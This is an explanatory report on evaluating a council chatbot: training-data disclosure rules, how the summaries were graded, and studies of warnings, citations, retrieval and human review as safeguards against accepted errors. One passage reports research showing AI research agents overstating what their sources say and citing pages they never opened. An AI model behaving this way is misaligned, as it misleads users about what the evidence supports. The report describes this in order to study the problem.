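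A developer that promises to release all its training data can't use material that it has permission to train on but no right to republish, which can include a newspaper's archive or its own users' conversations. Some projects also leave out public web pages to respect their owners' wishes. The team that built Lucie removed pages from sites whose robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go, barred Common Crawl's crawler as of July 2024, even if the pages were collected earlier. It also removed pages from sites without a robots.txt file.

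That last rule is cautious, since an owner who has no robots.txt file has not refused anything. The corpus would exclude the pages of a small council that never set one up, including its by-laws. A model trained on it might well contain less information about Veldhaven's parking fines than a commercial one does. But because the data is public, an employee could search it, find that the by-law is missing, and know not to rely on the model for the deadline.

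## What a deployer can learn about training data

Veldhaven will probably buy a commercial chatbot, so its employees will not be able to search the training data for a by-law, but they can read a description of the data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. California has had a similar law since January 2026.

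### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content that follows a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The template, in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers every stage of training and also applies to open models.

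| Subject | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, exact model versions, any earlier model it modified, date of release in the EU |
| Size | One of three ranges. For text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Content and languages | Types of content, languages (especially the EU's official ones), and regional characteristics if known |
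| Latest date | Month and year of the newest data, and whether training continues |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, general description of the others |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
| Pages it crawled itself | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
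| User data | Whether it trained on conversations or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of text that paid experts wrote |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content |

Some of these fields are less informative than they look. The top of the middle range for text is 10,000 times the bottom. Open Future, a European policy group, had proposed exact figures and criticizes the Commission in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for settling for approximate ranges. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind used by the developer, so a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text doesn't have to name a dataset of 300 billion tokens.

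The domain list covers only pages that the provider crawled itself. If the provider got Veldhaven's website through Common Crawl, the site counts as part of a public dataset and need not appear on the list. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders and other interested parties, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission varied how much detail its template requires about each type of source. The template requires the most detail about public datasets and the least about licensed ones, because rights holders already know about the contracts they are party to. Providers do not have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template properly, but it will not check individual works.

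A provider must publish the summary by the time it releases the model. For models released before August 2, 2025, the provider has until August 2, 2027, and may leave gaps in the summary if it explains why it cannot fill them. If it trains a model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

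The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 providers. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the copyright questions were mainly for companies that had not published summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. The deadline seems to have had an effect. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) July 29 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) July 30, a few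 days before enforcement began.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 topics that developers must cover on their websites:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- roughly how many data points there are
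- what kinds of data they are
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed them
- when it collected them, and whether it still does
- when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

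A Dutch council can read these disclosures as easily as a Californian can. But the topics they must cover do not include languages or domain names, which would interest a council most, and several topics require only a yes or no. OpenAI's disclosure describes the data for its systems together, so a buyer cannot use it to compare two OpenAI models.

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law. Besides its objections about trade secrets and compelled speech, xAI argues that the law is too vague. California replies that it wants only factual, high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In March 2026 the district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's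 appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. The duty to publish therefore remains in force, and no court has finally decided whether it is constitutional.

### Grading the summaries

To judge the quality of the EU summaries, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gives contact details. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplied by a weight for importance. The marks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a "transparency" grade, and those for accessibility and comprehension make up a "usefulness" grade.

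A search in January 2026 found no training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that did not mention the Act.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash (Poland) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
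| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft said that it follows the laws on personal information. SpeakLeash lost marks for sending readers to other papers for its sources, but it used an optional field to report that its data includes Polish legal and administrative text and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A Polish council would learn more from that answer than from most of the form.

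The grades are rough. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores with him, so nobody did a second, independent scoring. The paper says the overall score is the average of the section scores, but averaging the printed usefulness scores gives SmolLM3 about 70% and Bielik about 83%, which reverses their published order. A high grade also doesn't necessarily mean that a reader learns much. Bria got full marks for several sections that hardly applied to it, because it trained only on licensed data and the template requires almost no information about such data.

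The same team now keeps a running list, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page. By early December 2026, it had 80 summaries and another 46 models that the team believed needed a summary but for which it could find none. The large providers do much worse than the small ones in the original sample. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro has a C+ and a C. IBM ranked first in Stanford's transparency index, but its recent Granite models are among those without a summary, so a missing summary is weak evidence that a company is secretive in general.

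In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but did not give the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Google covered whole families of models in one document. Anthropic published separate documents for separate models, but described collection dates with phrases such as "some data was collected up to".

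### Reading two of OpenAI's summaries

A deployer can still learn something from a mediocre summary. In its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports training the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl, pages from OpenAI's own crawler (GPTBot), material from partners, users' conversations, and text that experts wrote for it. OpenAI also used text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so Astra could have picked up some of their mistakes.

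OpenAI states in both this document and the one for GPT-5.5 that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. If the provider moves Veldhaven's chatbot from GPT-5.5 to Astra, the old error rate is therefore a poor guide, and the council should run its whole test again. The summaries are less helpful for smaller updates, because OpenAI applies each summary to all later releases of the same model.

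Other answers raise more questions than they settle:

- OpenAI gives the newest data as "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026", and its crawling period as March 2013 to May 2026. Veldhaven cannot tell whether the model has seen a by-law from June. The starting date is odd too, since OpenAI was founded in 2015. It may refer to the age of the pages.
- It describes the language coverage as strong in English with "substantial representation across EU official languages". There is no figure for Dutch.
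- Where the template calls for domain names, OpenAI gives types of site, including "legal and government resources". Thousands of councils would fit that description.
- It used public datasets of images, audio and video but names none. That is possible under the 3% rule only if it used at least 34 datasets of each kind, because 33 datasets of at most 3% could not add up to the whole.
- It answers "no" to whether it trained on conversations with the model, and "yes" to whether it trained on data from its other products, among which it lists ChatGPT. Someone who stopped at the first answer would get the wrong idea.

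That last answer concerns "individuals using products such as ChatGPT" and depends on their settings. It does not establish what happens to a council's prompts under a business contract.

### What to ask and what to test

Veldhaven should send its remaining questions to the provider in writing before signing. If the provider declines to answer, Veldhaven can investigate most of them itself.

| Question for the provider | What Veldhaven can do without an answer |
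|---|---|
| What is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model has learned little or nothing? | Ask the chatbot about rules that changed in known months |
| How much of the text is Dutch, and how much of that comes from the Netherlands? | Look for Belgian rules in the answers |
| Did you crawl our website and the national database of by-laws? | Search the council's server logs for the crawler's name, and Common Crawl's public index for its pages |
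| Will you train on our prompts and documents? | Nothing reliable, so the contract must forbid it |
| What did you deliberately leave out? | Test the subjects that matter to the council |

Deployers can easily overlook the question about the Netherlands. Flemish towns also publish their rules in Dutch, but those rules follow Belgian law, so a model trained on plenty of Dutch text could still give a Veldhaven resident a Belgian deadline.

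A GPTBot entry in the server logs shows that OpenAI fetched a page, but OpenAI may have filtered it out before training. The council may also have asked crawlers to stay away years ago and forgotten, so it should check its robots.txt file.

Testing the model's recall is more direct than reconstructing its training data. The policy officer switches off web search and access to the council's documents, then asks 20 questions about national rules and 20 about Veldhaven's own. She chooses local rules that differ from those of most towns, because otherwise the chatbot could score well by giving the usual answer. Suppose it gets 18 of the national questions right and five of the local ones. She does not know whether the by-laws were missing from the training data or the model failed to retain them, but either way the council should not rely on the model's memory for local rules. She can then restore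 access to the documents and repeat the local questions to see how much the documents help.

This test finds gaps but does not replace the error rate from the 200 drafts.

These findings apply to one version of the model, so the contract should require notice before the provider changes it. Thirty days would be reasonable, since each marker needs about 33 hours to go through 200 drafts. The notice should name the new version and link to its training summary, and the council should be able to keep the old version until it finishes testing. A large provider may refuse these terms to a customer with 600 licences. Dutch ministries negotiate with Microsoft and Google through one office, and councils could try the same.

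### Tracing an answer to the training text

For a few models, anyone can look up where phrases from an answer occur in the training data. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025 for its open OLMo models. The tool finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. It discards short and common ones, such as "at the end of the", and shows documents that contain the rest. The search takes seconds because the institute indexed the entire training data in advance.

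Suppose OLMo told a resident that she could object to a parking fine "within thirty days of the date on the notice", and the tool found that phrase on the websites of three other towns. An employee would have good reason to suspect that the model had repeated a common rule instead of Veldhaven's, but could not be sure, because a match shows only that the text was in the training data, not that it caused the answer. The tool would also miss a page with the same rule in different words.

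Only OpenAI and Anthropic can build such an index for their models, because it requires the full text of the training data. Searching OLMo's index for text from a GPT-6 Astra answer would show what is in OLMo's public training data, which may differ from Astra's. The companies could run the search themselves and show customers only the matches, but each match would reveal some of the data they want to keep secret.

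### What full disclosure would and would not buy

If Veldhaven's provider published all its training data, the council could find out which of its by-laws were missing, authors could find out whether the company had copied their books, and researchers could check for benchmark questions. Veldhaven's own 200 requests are largely free of the risk that test questions are already in the training data, because the council has never published them. This holds only if the contract stops the provider from training on them.

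Full disclosure would be much less help to an employee who wants to know whether a particular answer is true. Suppose the council checks 100 local facts and finds 60 of them in the training data. The chatbot gets 51 of those 60 right, and ten of the other 40 right by inference or luck. Knowing that a fact was in the data would usefully raise the employee's confidence in the answer from 61% to 85%, but about one such answer in seven would still be wrong. The training data may also contain both the old by-law and the new one, and she could not tell from the list of sources which one the answer was based on.

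The links that many chatbots put under their answers usually lead to pages retrieved for that answer, and people easily confuse them with a list of training sources. The European Commission's template for training summaries requires retrieved pages to be listed only if the model also learns from them, so a summary may omit the website that a chatbot consults most often.

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers in which the Gemini chatbot had used the publisher's news articles, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about both training and retrieval. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court but does not bind it, the Advocate General found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. The chatbot had presumably retrieved them to answer users' questions. He therefore treated the questions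 about training as hypothetical.

A retrieved page is more useful than the training data for checking a single answer. An employee who searched trillions of tokens of training data for the deadline to contest a fine could find both fourteen days and thirty. If the chatbot links to the current by-law, she can open it and read the correct deadline.

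## Choosing safeguards

A link to the current by-law helps only if the employee opens it, and she often won't. Many safeguards have this weakness, because they depend on somebody acting on them. It is easier to judge a safeguard after deciding which number it should lower:

harm = number of questions × error rate × acceptance rate × average cost per error

Retrieval should lower the chatbot's error rate, and a warning should make people less likely to accept its answers. A log of answers reduces the harm from each error, because the council can find everyone who received the same wrong deadline and give them the right one.

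*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people deal with chatbot errors. It separates four steps: doubting an answer, trying to check it, checking it successfully and changing what one does. A safeguard can work at one step and fail at the next. All 18 studies covered reliance, but only six covered checking and two covered doubt, so it is often unclear where a safeguard failed.

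### Warning labels

A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes costs almost nothing, but Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial they reviewed, 186 medical students diagnosed three cases and then saw contrary advice attributed to ChatGPT (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*). Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one.

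That result is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems, because the students relied so little on ChatGPT that a warning could hardly reduce their reliance. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so the trial could not show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice.

A disclaimer had some benefit in a trial where some of the advice was clearly wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave about 400 people hard logic questions from an American law school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. When the advice was wrong and differed from their own answer, they kept their answer 44% of the time without a disclaimer and 56% of the time with one reminding them to verify the information. With the disclaimer, they also followed correct advice slightly more often. But it did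 not clearly help when people estimated the number of objects in a picture. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, so the trial could not show whether a disclaimer still helps after an employee has seen it hundreds of times.

Warnings can also create doubt without changing what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Labels disclosing this tendency made people rate the chatbot as less objective but had little effect on how susceptible they were to its advice. A label disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI made no measurable difference. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may even take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, though this is an argument, not an experimental result.

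More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. Veldhaven could use its own test results to write a warning such as "This chatbot often gets the deadline for contesting a parking fine wrong. Check Article 12 of the parking by-law." The warning may become wrong when the provider changes the model, so the council would have to update it after each new test.

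### Retrieval and source links

Retrieval reduces errors most on material the model has learned least about. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. On exam questions, retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 92.7% to 93.0%. On cases published after the models' training data ended, it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% and the accuracy of a weaker model, Gemma 3, from 37.5% to 60.2%.

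Local by-laws are probably more like the new cases than like the exam questions. However, these figures cover only the questions for which the assistant found enough evidence, fewer than half of each set. A council should find out what its chatbot does when it doesn't find enough evidence.

The links that come with retrieval are supposed to lower the acceptance rate by making answers easier to check, but this requires the linked page to support the answer. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Every link from GPT-5.4 worked, yet the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims.

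When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The method may exaggerate the problem, because it treats a link at the end of a passage as the source for every unlinked sentence before it. Results from other audits vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which it ranged from 78% to 94%.

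Newer models still overstate the evidence in their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used a language model to compare the conclusions in AI-written reports with the documents they cited. The model rated about a quarter of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6, and about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5, as materially stronger or broader than the evidence. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. If a council by-law allows fourteen days but gives hospital patients longer, a chatbot could leave out the exception. An employee who checks the by-law only for the number will find it and may miss the exception too.

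Most people do not open the sources that AI-written answers cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and even then the highest click rate was about 12%. Often an answer contains no link to open. In the conversations analysed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), 31.9% of answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation appealed to research, experts or other authorities, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

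Sources can still help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people agreed with the chatbot.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was wrong | Agreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
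| An explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% |

People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw sources without an explanation. An explanation alone made them more likely to agree with an answer, whether or not it was right. Chatbots that provide sources usually explain their answers too, and when people saw both, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as when they saw neither.

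In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open any. The people who opened a source may have been more careful anyway, and they still answered most of these questions wrongly, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

Chanda and colleagues found a similar danger among 46 doctors, who could not ignore the sources because they had to rate each one. The assistant raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the wrong answer, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and errors with plausible citations may simply be harder to spot.

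A deployer can make checking easier by showing the evidence beside the claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link a chatbot's claims to the data behind them. In an experiment with 90 people and a chatbot that was occasionally wrong, people tended to judge its wrong claims as less accurate when they had these citations. Veldhaven could show the relevant article of the by-law, with its date, next to each deadline in a draft.

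### Expressed uncertainty and abstention

A chatbot can show how uncertain its answers are, which is meant to lower the acceptance rate by getting people to check the doubtful ones. It can also decline to answer, which lowers the error rate.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure" can reduce reliance. Formal confidence ratings are harder to interpret. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked, so she would not need to. The researchers also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, in which confidence and source indicators had small effects on how people judged a sample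 answer. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment did not measure whether anyone checked the answer.

Uncertainty markers can also make people less likely to follow good advice. Bo and colleagues highlighted the words to which the model had given a low probability. This raised resistance to wrong advice from 44% to 62%, but the rate at which people followed correct advice fell from 66% to 52%. That fall could be due to chance. Word probabilities are only a rough guide to truth, since a model may give "fee" a low probability because "charge" would fit equally well, yet give a high probability to a wrong date beside it.

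Abstention prevents wrong answers from appearing, but it also withholds some useful ones. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for each right one it lost. That trade-off is excellent when employees ask about appeal deadlines but poor when they want newsletter headlines. Abstention helps less if the employee responds to "I don't know" by guessing or asking another chatbot.

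### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing measures make people stop and think, for example by requiring their own answer before showing the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that, in single decisions, these measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence risk in which three such measures failed. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing can make the bias worse.

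In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the advice. When wrong advice differed from their own answer, people with no other safeguard still switched to it 56% of the time. Answering first is therefore not enough, at least on questions this hard, where people had little reason to trust their own answers.

Users also often found the measures that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). An employee with sixty letters to finish may type anything into the box to get to the draft.

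The method suits questions of judgement, such as whether a resident's reasons justify a late objection, better than questions of fact. A receptionist who does not know a deadline gains nothing by guessing it, and if she looks it up first, she no longer needs the chatbot's answer. In a useful variation for letters, the employee copies the deadline and fee from the by-law into her request, so that the chatbot supplies only the wording. She then has to check only that the draft has kept the same deadline and fee.

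### Staff training

In the Pakistan trial, ChatGPT misled doctors even though all the participants had taken the same course on AI. Training therefore does not always prevent doctors from being misled. The trial can't show whether training makes this less likely, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

Training may work better if it covers the chatbot's known mistakes rather than general scepticism, as the study of specific failure descriptions suggests. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a lesson on AI's unreliability as a source lowered people's trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements it had produced. Veldhaven already has ten wrong drafts from its accuracy test. Having employees spend an hour looking for the errors in those drafts, and then showing them where the correct rules are, would probably be more useful than a lecture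 on how language models work. The council should keep different drafts for its next seeded-error test, so that employees can't rely on remembering the errors.

Training can also correct mistaken beliefs about the tool, such as the State Farm lawyer's belief that Irys checked citations.

### "A human checks everything"

Many organisations respond to every concern about chatbots by promising that a human will check the output. Checking can greatly reduce how often people accept wrong answers if the checker has enough time, understands the subject and can consult a source other than the chatbot. Organisations often assume that these conditions are met.

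Veldhaven's markers needed ten minutes per draft. At that rate, checking 3,000 drafts a month would take 500 hours, or more than three full-time jobs. Employees who have only four minutes per draft will skip part of the check. More time would not always be enough, because, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes, people who have no procedure for checking answers in a field have limited means of judging the advice. For example, a communications officer can improve the tone of a letter about building permits without being able to tell that it cites the wrong rule.

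Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer is not an independent check. In a small preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again using follow-up prompts, such as telling it that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 tasks, they submitted the same answer as before.

Without time, knowledge or an independent source, the reviewer is responsible for checking letters but has no real way to do so. Once the council can blame her for a wrong letter, its managers have little reason to ask whether anyone in her position could have caught the mistake.

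Defenders of human review reply that a named person who must answer for a text reads it more carefully than someone who merely passes it on. Goddard and colleagues list accountability among the ways to reduce automation bias, and the bonuses and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. This evidence is indirect, but it supports the view that people check more when they face consequences for being wrong.

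Skilled review can also work. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors corrected 110 of their own wrong answers after seeing the assistant's advice and abandoned 23 right ones. They knew the subject, had already formed an opinion and had the sources in front of them. Even so, they gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the assistant was wrong.

The court cases suggest that accountability has limits, since many lawyers have filed false citations without checking them even though they can lose money and reputation for it. The cases cannot show how many errors accountability prevented. I think accountability gives people a reason to check but not the time or knowledge to do it.

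Adding a second reviewer helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If one employee passes 40% of wrong drafts and a colleague independently does the same, only 16% should get past both. But some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the wrong drafts contain an obvious error, which each reviewer misses 10% of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which each misses 70% of the time. Each reviewer still passes 40% on average, but together they pass

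½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.7² = 25%

The result is worse if the second reviewer checks less carefully because a colleague has already read the draft, as seems to have happened among the Pennsylvania lawyers. The second person would help more by doing a different job. One employee could read the whole letter while another looked up the deadline and fee in the by-law without seeing the draft.

Veldhaven can test its own arrangement by repeating the seeded-error test. It could have all employees sign their letters, and give a randomly chosen half the relevant by-law beside each draft and extra time to check it. If the acceptance rate for seeded errors falls only in that half, signing alone was not enough.

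### Narrowing the tasks and documents

The council can also use the chatbot for fewer tasks. If it stops using the chatbot for parking letters, the chatbot can't get them wrong, whether or not employees heed warnings and follow links. This works best when errors are concentrated in a few tasks. In the earlier example, parking letters made up a tenth of the drafts but four of the ten errors. The council would still need to compare the chatbot's drafts with the ones employees write themselves. Keeping the chatbot away from consequential tasks also makes the remaining errors less serious on average.

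Restricting the documents is less certain to work. Limiting the collection to current by-laws excludes old leaflets and other towns' rules, but New York's chatbot misstated the law even though it drew on official information. The council should also instruct the chatbot to abstain when the search finds nothing, and test whether it does.

If the council limits which tasks employees may use the chatbot for, they may take the forbidden tasks to a chatbot on their own phones, where the council has no log and no control over documents. The limits therefore need to come with a convenient alternative, such as a page with the current deadlines or a colleague who answers the phone.

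TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) recommends logging a chatbot's answers for later review. It also recommends narrowing the chatbot's scope, or pausing its expansion, if the organisation cannot tell whether people verify answers, review them or refer high-stakes questions to a human. This is sound advice because a deployer can narrow a task today but may need months to find out whether training or a new review procedure works.

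In the table, "strong" would mean consistent results from several trials in ordinary workplaces, and no safeguard has that.

| Safeguard | Quantity it should lower | Strength of evidence | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Acceptance rate | Moderate, with weak and mixed effects | Almost none |
| Warning about specific failures | Acceptance rate | Limited but promising | A little reading |
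| Retrieval | Error rate | Moderate, if the search finds the right document | Little, apart from slower answers |
| Source links | Acceptance rate | Moderate for a small benefit; plausible links can mislead | Time to open and read them |
| Expressed uncertainty | Acceptance rate | Mixed | Some good advice ignored |
| Abstention | Error rate | Good in model tests, little from workplaces | Some useful answers lost |
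| Deciding first | Acceptance rate | Mixed, and depends on the task | Extra time and frustration |
| Staff training | Acceptance rate | Weak for general courses | Hours away from other work |
| Named reviewer | Acceptance rate | Mostly indirect | Time to check, and blame for misses |
| Second reviewer | Acceptance rate | Little direct evidence with chatbots | Another person's time |
| Narrower tasks | Number of questions, error rate and cost per error | Follows from the arithmetic, if staff comply | Chatbot unavailable for some work |
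| Narrower documents | Error rate | Limited | More questions left unanswered |
| Log of answers | Cost per error | Little direct evidence | Less privacy |

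## Weighing the risks against the purpose

Almost every safeguard in the table costs somebody time or withholds a useful answer, and none removes all the errors. The council therefore has to decide, for each use, whether the chatbot is worth the errors that remain. A simple rule covers the case where nobody reviews an answer except the employee who asked for it. The use pays when

benefit per answer > error rate × acceptance rate × cost of an accepted error

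The benefit is mostly the time the employee saves, minus the licence fee and the time she normally spends reading the answer. The average loss from an accepted error should include everyone's losses, such as the income a resident misses and the hours a caseworker spends correcting the mistake.

### Two uses in Veldhaven

All the money values in this example are invented. Veldhaven puts the benefit at €4 per answer, which is a little over five minutes of an employee's time at €45 an hour. In its test of 200 drafts, 5% contained an error, and in its seeded-error test, 40% of the errors were accepted. So 2% of answers, or one in 50, contain an error that somebody accepts.

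An accepted error in a meeting summary costs €40 on average, perhaps because two people prepare the wrong document. Wrong advice on a benefit claim costs €500, because a resident may go without income for weeks.

| Use | Error rate | Acceptance rate | Cost of review | Total cost per answer | Left from the €4 benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 5% | 40% | none | €0.80 | €3.20 |
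| Benefit advice | 5% | 40% | none | €10.00 | −€6.00 |
| Benefit advice with a review | 5% | 10% | €3 | €5.50 | −€1.50 |
| Benefit advice from checked documents only | 1% | 40% | none | €2.00 | €2.00 |

Summaries pass, but unreviewed benefit advice fails. Reviewing the advice costs €3 per draft and prevents €7.50 of harm, but even with review this use loses money. The €3 estimate is also optimistic, because it covers only four minutes at €45 an hour and Veldhaven's markers needed ten minutes per draft. A ten-minute review would cost €7.50, more than the chatbot saves.

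Restricting the chatbot to checked documents would make it worth using only if this cut the error rate to about 1%. The use would break even at 2%, so the council has to show that the rate is lower. Five errors in 500 marked answers would not be enough evidence, because the Wilson interval would extend to 2.3%, but ten errors in 1,000 would be, with an upper limit of 1.8%. Caseworkers may also check less when they know the documents are reliable, but at a 1% error rate the chatbot would still be worth using as long as they accepted fewer than 80% of the errors.

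The council should apply the rule to each use separately. Suppose an accepted error in an ordinary draft costs €50. Veldhaven would then gain about €10,600 a month from the 3,000 drafts and 500 summaries, but lose €2,400 from unreviewed benefit advice. A single calculation for the whole chatbot would show a net gain of about €8,200 and hide the use that harms residents.

### How far the rates can move

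Both rates come from samples, so the council should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values of each. These are 2.7% and 9.0% for the error rate, and 31% and 50% for the acceptance rate. Summaries still pass with both rates at their highest, at a cost of €1.80 per answer, and benefit advice still fails with both at their lowest, at a cost of about €4.20.

That second result is close. Each employee in the seeded-error test saw two errors, and allowing for this lowers the bottom of the acceptance interval to 29%. With both rates at their lowest, the cost is then about €3.90, just below the benefit. But both rates are unlikely to be that low together. A 95% range for their product puts the cost at roughly €5 to €20 per answer, so the conclusion does not change.

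A larger doubt is whether the rates apply to these tasks at all, because Veldhaven measured them on letters, notes and web pages. Until the council has tested each task, it can calculate the highest tolerable share of answers with an accepted error by dividing the benefit of an answer by the cost of an accepted error. This limit is 10% for summaries and 0.8% for benefit advice. Summaries would therefore pass even if almost a quarter were wrong and employees accepted 40% of those.

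Error rates can also differ within a task. In the earlier example, 20% of parking letters were wrong, compared with about 3% of the other drafts. If employees accept 40% of the errors in both, unreviewed parking letters cost more than they save when an accepted error costs more than €50. For the other drafts, the threshold is about €300.

Caseworkers make mistakes without a chatbot too, and the rule doesn't account for this. If their advice already causes €3 of harm per answer, the chatbot adds only €7. That is still more than the €4 it saves, but subtracting the existing harm could allow a use that narrowly fails the rule to pass.

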